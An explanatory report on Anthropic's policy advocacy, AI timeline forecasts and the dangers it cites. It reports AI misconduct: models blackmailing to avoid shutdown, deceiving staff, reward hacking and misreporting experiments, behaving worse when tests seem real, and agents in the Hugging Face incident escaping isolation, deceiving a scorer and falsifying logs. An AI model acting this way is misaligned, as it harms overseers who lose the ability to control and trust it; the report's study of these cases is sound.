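# Anthropic's policy advocacy: transparency, third-party testing and chip export controls

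## Anthropic and what it has asked governments to do

Anthropic is an American company that builds large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic in 2021 with five others. Since 2023 it has pressed governments, above all the US government, to regulate companies like itself. It wants laws that make developers publish their safety procedures and test results, and it wants outside testing of the most capable models. It also wants the government to have legal power to stop a dangerous release, limits on the speed of development, and strict controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

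### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a declared public purpose alongside profit. Willison (2026) compared the company's filings and found that this purpose was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 and "the long term benefit of humanity" in later versions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a balance between that purpose, the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each gets, and only shareholders can sue over the balance, so the duty allows directors to be cautious when caution reduces profit but does little to require it.

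The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed four trustees as of October 2026: the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. On almost all other shareholder decisions, a single share that the seven founders hold jointly carries 50.1% of the vote.

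Outside investors therefore cannot vote down a policy position that costs the company money. The founders still have a financial stake, since each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. However, each has pledged to give away 80% of them.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The market valued the company at more than $2 trillion for part of that day. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reported from the prospectus that revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times the $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, according to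 PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), which cited figures from the Wall Street Journal. However, Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, described payment data from more than 70,000 US companies that showed OpenAI gaining ground.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei has long warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, and he has had to explain why he builds it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster is not fixed, but depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and safeguard their models, and on how societies govern them. If so, a careful developer can do good by working at the frontier, provided that it leads other developers to be careful too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", as opposed to a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes companies to cut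 corners.

Anthropic's safety practices are supposed to spread partly through imitation, since rivals can adopt any technique it publishes, and partly through hiring. Amodei says that many recruits join because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He concludes that the total risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

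Amodei concedes that a company's pull on its rivals to compete on safety is strongest when it leads, and that a leading company also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, accepted that this pull is real but still thought the bargain a bad one. He argued that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that the standard of safety at the "top" is "still woefully inadequate". He added that if the pull works to some extent from second place, as Amodei says, a company need not lead to exert it.

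Neither man has much evidence. Amodei relies on his memory of hiring conversations and his judgement of the company's record, and nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. There is evidence, though, that voluntary good practice does not last on its own. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years, and that no external standard had prevented this.

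Anthropic agrees that setting an example is not enough. Its *Policy* page, which sets out its current positions, argues that industry alone should not govern a technology moving this fast. The company therefore also lobbies, often by adopting a practice and then asking governments to impose it on everyone. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. He also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, and by the end of November he had made this requirement one of five elements of a proposed federal law.

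### The vocabulary of the debate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since that standard moves every few months, legislators look for something they can count, and they have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a language model a common estimate is

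C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is the threshold in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its proposal of June 2026, which would also exempt any company with no more than $500 million in AI revenue and no more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The exemption fits an older theme. A commentary in Lawfare on an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 noted how often he asks lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

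Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Its advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts.

Chips are a matter of policy because training an advanced model takes so much computation that a developer needs thousands of them. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, while ten thousand such chips would need about a month. Chip export controls forbid the sale of advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries, or require a licence for it. Anthropic wants strict controls on both the chips and the machines. It also wants protection against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives a developer with fewer chips a cheaper way to catch up.

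Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. A mild case is a coding model that rigs its tests instead of fixing the program. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the model follows the instructions of a user who wants to do harm.

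A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023. Anthropic names a dangerous ability in advance, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and ties stricter security and safeguards to the result. One threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, noted that the company had recently declared it met this threshold. Anthropic writes the policy, judges whether it has complied, and can change the terms. In February 2026 it dropped an earlier pledge to unilaterally hold back training if its safeguards fell behind.

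Developers also publish safety documents called system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the model's tests, abilities and risks. A risk report appears periodically and covers all of a developer's models, including any that only its own staff use. Disclosure laws in California and New York now require large developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, but the laws do not require approval before a release.

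Two government bodies test frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. Both started in 2023 as "AI Safety Institutes" and took their present names in 2025. Anthropic voluntarily submits its systems to both before release. In June 2026, Amodei was still asking the US government to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

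Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. States have passed most American AI rules so far, so a federal act that preempts them could leave less regulation in force than before. In June 2025 the Senate was considering a draft that would have barred states from passing AI laws for ten years. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* recounted that Amodei opposed the draft in a newspaper article and asked for a national transparency standard. In November 2026 he said that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

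### The requests, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic lobbies on many issues besides catastrophic risk, including permits for power lines, child protection, and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. The table covers only its main requests on AI safety and chips.

| Date | Occasion | Request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee | Test and audit powerful new models, pay for research on how to measure them, and secure the supply chain |
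| March 2024 | Policy paper on third-party testing | Set up a system in which outside bodies test frontier models |
| August 2024 | Letter to California's governor on SB 1047, a safety bill | Treat the amended bill as probably worth its costs |
| October 2024 | Policy paper on "targeted regulation" | Pass narrow rules on catastrophic risk within 18 months |
| March 2025 | Submission to the White House on its AI Action Plan | Test models for national security risks and tighten chip export controls |
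| June 2025 | Amodei's article in the New York Times | Drop the ten-year freeze on state laws and set a federal transparency standard |
| September 2025 | Endorsement of California's SB 53 | Enact the state's disclosure law |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* | Begin with transparency laws that spare smaller companies, and keep advanced chips from China |
| 10 June 2026 | Advanced AI Framework | Require independent evaluation and give the government power to block or deter dangerous releases |
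| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Require embedded evaluators, limit the pace of development among democracies, and seek coordination with China |
| 30 November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Pass a federal law on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing |

Anthropic's requests became less strict before they became stricter. In 2023 Amodei asked for tests and audits. By the middle of 2025 the company's main request was disclosure, and in 2026 it asked for testing again, along with much stronger measures. Anthropic says it made the latest change because the models have changed. It now holds that transparency "alone is no longer sufficient", and Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

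Others attribute Anthropic's requests to its market position. In 2025 the White House's AI adviser accused the company of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the company at the public's expense. When the June 2026 proposals came out, Axios expected fresh accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it is asking to slow.

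Anthropic's requests may follow from what it says it believes about AI, from its commercial interest, or from both. It is easy to see how the requests in the table could benefit it commercially. A leading company can gain from a rule that slows every company, and one that already publishes system cards loses little when the law requires its rivals to do the same. But Amodei's strategy is to make safety profitable, so a request that profits Anthropic may still be sincere. The cases that could distinguish the two motives are those where they conflict: a rule that would hurt Anthropic more than its competitors, or a measure that its beliefs seem to call for but that it has never requested.

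## The forecast of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Anthropic expects AI systems to outdo the best human experts within a few years, and many of its requests to governments would make little sense without that expectation. It calls such a system "powerful AI". *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay on the good that AI could do, introduced the term and listed the properties a model would need to qualify.

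### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei named six properties:

- The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It has every means of working that a person has at a computer, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It can order materials or direct an experiment, and does so more skilfully than the most capable people.
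- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

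He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", where "country" refers to the millions of fast copies. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission on chip exports sent to the US Commerce Department in April, uses a looser definition. It keeps the phrase about a country and describes a model that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners, but doesn't mention the copies or their speed. The omission matters little in practice, because a developer with enough chips to train such a model could use them to run many copies of it.

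Amodei avoids the more common term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which he finds imprecise and loaded with "sci-fi baggage and hype". Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* observed that other people might call his powerful AI AGI or superintelligence. The three ideas overlap but are not the same. Definitions of AGI usually stress competence at nearly all the intellectual work that people do, whereas powerful AI could be poor at some kinds of work as long as it surpassed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. A single copy of powerful AI need not exceed human ability by as much as a superintelligence would, though a million copies working together might achieve things that no human organisation could.

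Amodei also rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world within days. Cells take time to grow, some sciences lack data, and people and laws hold up many technically feasible projects. He therefore expected the main benefits, such as the defeat of most diseases, to take five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. These delays should not reassure governments too much, because some dangers, such as cyberattacks, do not depend on slow biological experiments and could come well before the cures.

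### How the dates have moved

In October 2024 Amodei thought that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though he also saw ways it could take much longer. Six months later Anthropic told the Commerce Department that it might emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay about the dangers published in January 2026, Amodei saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. In June, in the essay that accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposal, he wrote that another year or two of progress at the established rate would probably be enough, which implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

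The earliest date has therefore slipped from 2026 to the middle of 2027. In all four statements it was between one and two years away, as one would expect if the forecast were simply receding as time passed. But Anthropic's confidence has also changed. "As early as 2026" gives only the earliest plausible date, so a later arrival would not prove it wrong. The June statement is bolder because it concerns what is likely. If the trend holds until the middle of 2028 and powerful AI has still not appeared, Amodei will have been wrong.

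Late 2026 has come without powerful AI, by Anthropic's own account. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, described the model as not seeming close to being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, which a country of geniuses could presumably do.

### The scaling argument

Amodei bases his forecast of a short timeline on three premises: AI systems have improved predictably for more than a decade as developers trained them with more computation, this improvement will continue for at least a little longer, and AI now helps with AI research, which should make progress faster than the old trend. If all this is right, he wrote in January, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything.

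The regularities behind the first premise are called scaling laws. In the 2020 paper that Anthropic cited to the Commerce Department, the law for training compute has the form

L = (C₀ / C)^α

where L is a measure of the model's error in predicting the next fragment of text, C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant, and α is about 0.05. Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. Each further reduction of 11% takes ten times as much compute again, so steady improvement requires exponential growth in computation. The industry has supplied it. Anthropic cited figures showing that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010 and grown 350 million times in 13 years.

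The scaling law predicts a model's errors on text, but no one can tell from it how low the error rate must be for a model to run a laboratory. Amodei relies on a broader observation, that models get predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". That summarises the record well, but it covers only the skills that researchers have managed to test. It also describes the direction and speed of progress without showing how far today's models are from powerful AI. That distance has to be judged, and the forecast of "a year or two" depends heavily on the judgement.

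#### Will the trend continue?

So far there is little sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests into a single index of AI ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the index, scoring above the earlier trend. They also found that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, slower than the fourfold annual growth implied by a doubling every six months. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since the first covers all new chips and the second covers the training of individual models. Still, if growth in training compute slowed to the pace of chip supply, better methods would have to make up the difference, and the forecast would depend more heavily on AI's help with research.

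The distance left is harder to assess, and results on tests of practical work are mixed. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its announcement of the model. The speed of that rise is strong evidence for Amodei's view of the trend, but the level is less favourable to him, since the model still fell short on more than half of the projects, and few of those would require the ability of a Nobel Prize winner. Epoch AI also tested whether six models could automate its own jobs, using 11 realistic tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Its conclusion in October was "not yet", according to Mantell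 and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

#### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In 2024 Amodei thought that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would come to limit progress. By January 2026 the prospect of AI building better AI had become one of his main reasons for urgency. He wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work substantially, and that it might be only one to two years before one generation of models could build the next on its own. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, another of the founders, said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

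According to internal figures Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). These figures show that the work has changed, but they are a poor measure of how much research has sped up. Longer code isn't necessarily more useful, and a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait just as long for chips to run it on.

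*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by Epoch AI, which asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the published paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the type of chip used for AI, to run experiments.

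Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the results over similar running times, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from older techniques. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported their results misleadingly. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). Newer models that had probably seen the paper during their training did better but still failed to match its result, so a shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle.

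Owen and Bye concluded that AI is far from automating AI research, though they called recent progress exceptionally fast. They tested the models on a single problem and compared them with a published success, a standard that many human researchers with the same budget would probably not have met either. The result is more relevant to Clark's prediction than to Amodei's premise, because AI can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the ideas and check the results.

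The AI research threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns that kind of speed-up. A model meets the threshold if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached this point, but SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident of this than before.

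Anthropic changed its position over two weeks in the autumn, according to Zinner's comparison of successive versions of its prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on anything it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

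The declaration deserves more weight than an essay, since a company can face lawsuits over misleading statements in a prospectus. But it is itself a forecast, so it supports the "country of geniuses" forecast less than it appears to. Zinner pointed out that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Acting on expectations can reasonably be defended, because benchmark scores come out months after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for them to confirm an acceleration will learn of it late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

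### Rival forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports its survey from April and May 2026, gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both dates are more than twenty years after Anthropic's.

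Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist in each group thought 80% likely. The experts' median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 on that assumption, or about 20% without it. By a similar rough calculation, the chance without that assumption passes 50% in the later 2050s.

The panel and Anthropic disagree partly because they are forecasting different milestones. The panel's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, which is a much lower standard than a Nobel Prize winner. However, it must do so in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be on sale, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. High running costs, or a single profession that proved hard to automate, could delay this milestone for years after a country of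 geniuses had begun work in biology and mathematics.

Differing definitions are unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years. The panellists also expect slower progress, though one of their short-term forecasts soon began to look cautious. The institute asked them to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. The best result when the survey opened in April was 1.5 hours. Before it closed in May, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left. This suggests that the panel may have underestimated the current speed of progress. Its forecast for 2050 could still be right, because the occupations that are hardest to automate may remain so long after software work has been automated.

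Other forecasters' predictions are closer to Anthropic's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a group known for a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, even the group member with the shortest forecast gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds largely because METR, a non-profit evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Because both forecasts draw on what has been happening inside Anthropic, theirs is not independent evidence for Anthropic's.

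Such forecasts change considerably. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracked public predictions from 2023 to 2026 and found that almost every forecaster who revised a date during 2025 moved it later, while all those who revised one between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A government that based its policy on the latest forecast would have changed that policy twice in two years.

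### Why the date matters for legislation

Amodei compares Congress to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote in June that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to pass a law.

Suppose a law takes three years to pass. If powerful AI is two years away, a bill introduced today will take effect a year too late. If powerful AI is twenty years away, legislators can watch the technology for seventeen years and still finish in time. Waiting would also help them write a better law, because they would know much more about the systems it had to govern.

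Legislators do not know which forecast is right, so they have to consider the consequences of each mistake. If they act on the two-year forecast and powerful AI takes twenty, companies will spend many years complying with rules that may address the wrong dangers. Acting on the twenty-year forecast would leave no rules in place if powerful AI arrives in two. The second mistake is worse if the dangers are as great as Anthropic believes, but the first also does harm, and stricter laws would do more of it. This favours starting with measures that would burden companies little if the two-year forecast is wrong and would be useful if it is right.

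Anthropic describes its early requests in similar terms. Amodei wrote that the company had concentrated on policies that "preserve optionality", prepare governments to react quickly, or help the public see what is coming. His examples were disclosure laws, chip export controls and collecting data on how AI affects jobs. Much of the case for chip controls, unlike the other two, depends on the short forecast. If powerful AI is two years away, the controls have to hold China back only for a short time. Over twenty years, China would have a much better chance of building its own chip industry.

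If powerful AI might arrive in 2026 and laws take several years to pass, Anthropic should have asked for binding rules in 2023 or 2024. Yet its main request in 2025 was still disclosure. Amodei explains this partly by saying that few policymakers would have listened while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology. That may be true, but Anthropic still had reason to start asking early because legislatures are slow.

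His other, better reason is that nobody knew then what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could have missed the most important ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. This is a strong argument against writing detailed safety requirements into a statute in 2024, but a weaker one against giving a government agency the power to act and letting it fill in the details later, an approach Anthropic did not propose until June 2026.

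## The dangers Anthropic names and the policy each one supports

To decide what to regulate, a government needs to know what could go wrong with powerful AI, not just how soon it will arrive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compared powerful AI to 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and considered what a national security adviser should fear from them. They might be hostile. They might obey anyone, including terrorists, or a dictator might control them. Even if they were peaceful, they could put millions of people out of work, and the changes they brought could cause unforeseen harm.

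In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for a shorter list of dangers in its Advanced AI Framework. They are loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic chose them because the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and frontier models could plausibly contribute to it soon. The list omits AI-assisted autocracy, which Amodei's essay discusses at length.

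### Misalignment

Amodei cites tests in which models deceived, blackmailed and cheated even though their developers had tried to train them not to. He thinks these results refute the view, which some people hold, that an AI trained to follow instructions has no more reason to rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner.

He also rejects the opposite view, that a sufficiently capable AI will inevitably try to seize control. As he describes the argument for it, developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with almost all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general, eventually at humanity's expense. Amodei calls this a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof. He says it assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Real models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training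 mostly selects among them.

His own worry is less specific. Training is unpredictable and produces many strange behaviours, and he expects some of them to be persistent, coherent and destructive. A model might, for example, imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction or take a moral idea to a murderous extreme. He concludes that misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", but not inevitable or even probable from first principles. He thinks developers can reduce the risk through better training, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and monitoring, and that laws should bind careless developers.

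Amodei's evidence in January came mainly from Anthropic's own experiments. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived the company's employees and worked against them. When they told it that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other developers' models often did the same. In another experiment, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided it was a "bad person". The problem disappeared when the researchers changed the instructions to invite cheating.

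Critics have called such experiments entrapment. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real training tasks. The experiments support his claim that models are unpredictable, since few people would have guessed that permission to cheat would make a model better behaved. They don't show how often misalignment occurs in normal use. They also give limited reassurance that misalignment can be fixed, because researchers had to find the fault before they could correct it.

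Faults in AI models may become harder to find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it treated an evaluation as real, it behaved worse. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, which is a problem for Anthropic because its main policy request is mandatory testing.

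#### The pessimists' reply

Many pessimists think Amodei has answered a weaker argument than theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of them, has argued that an AI with a hundred goals would be as dangerous as an AI with one, because power and resources would help it achieve all of them. On this view, pessimists describe an AI with a single goal only to make the argument easier to explain. The argument requires only that the AI plan well enough to work out that power is useful, even if it never learned to value power for its own sake.

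A commenter in *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised a different objection, which was that humanity might plausibly cope with 50 million geniuses, but those geniuses could build trillions of much faster ones, and the essay stops before that point. Amodei can't easily dismiss this, because he expects AI to build its successors.

The pessimists are right that having many goals does not remove the incentive to gain power. Amodei has a stronger case when he doubts that anyone can predict from theory how training will shape a model. People can observe whether current methods produce systems that persistently pursue their goals by means their developers never intended, and in July 2026 they observed this happening.

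### The attack on Hugging Face

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal model that it described as highly persistent. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

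The agents were trying to get a passing score. The test's designers had accidentally made some tasks impossible, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found one within hours, but they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

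METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gain information for the group. One agent coordinated much of the work and handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

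The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had to rely on AI tools they called "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR also acknowledged that it chose some of its wording partly to avoid deterring other companies from inviting investigators. The exact numbers may therefore be somewhat wrong, but the messages leave little doubt that the agents coordinated an attack nobody had asked for. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some matters remained undisclosed.

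Both sides of the argument about misalignment can cite this attack. The agents acquired allies, access and ways to hide their conduct because these helped them get a score, much as the pessimists' theory predicts. But the attack also had specific causes that a developer can fix, including impossible tasks and a shared system that let the agents communicate.

Amodei wrote in a September 2026 essay that the incident had helped convince him that AI development must slow down. It had done little damage, but he argued that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Berkowitz (2026) reported the warning on 12 September in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown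 in AI development*, so the danger Amodei described could begin between March and September 2027.

For this to happen, the agents' abilities would have to grow very quickly, defenders would have to fail to keep up, and developers would have to leave the misalignment uncorrected even though the incident had shown them what to look for. The last condition may be more likely than it seems, because the problem extends well beyond OpenAI. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and in July Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Amodei's date is a guess that the incident alone cannot confirm, but the incident does show that less capable systems already combine the coordination, persistence and disregard for instructions that he fears.

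### Biological weapons

Amodei considers biology the most dangerous form of misuse. An attacker needs both the skill to make a weapon and the desire to kill on a vast scale, and few people have both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million has the skill and one in ten million has the desire. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both in a population of 300 million is

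300,000,000 × (1/1,000,000) × (1/10,000,000) = 0.00003

If AI gave everyone the skill, the number would be 30. Amodei thinks the present number is even lower than this calculation suggests, because people with the necessary training tend to have stable lives and much to lose.

AI would not give everyone the skill, since an attacker would still need materials, patience and practical competence. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This is the company's own estimate, and a very small chance would still be small after doubling. The argument depends more on how fast models are improving and how many people a successful attack could kill. Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people may not be drawn to a slow, indiscriminate weapon that could infect them too. He doesn't expect attacks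 to begin as soon as they become possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years.

This danger provides an unusually clear case for regulation. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block dangerous biological answers, and on some models they account for nearly 5% of running costs. A rival could save that money by leaving the filters out, while the public would bear the added risk. Amodei also supports a law requiring suppliers of made-to-order DNA to screen their orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Such a law would be useful even if AI models never improved again.

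### Cyberattack and Claude Mythos Preview

In January Amodei discussed cyberattacks only briefly, because they are less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. By June they had become his main example of a danger that had arrived. Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic withheld the model from general release but gave access to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

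Outside tests confirmed that the model was a considerable advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), described a simulated attack on a company network that required 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and was the first model to complete it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

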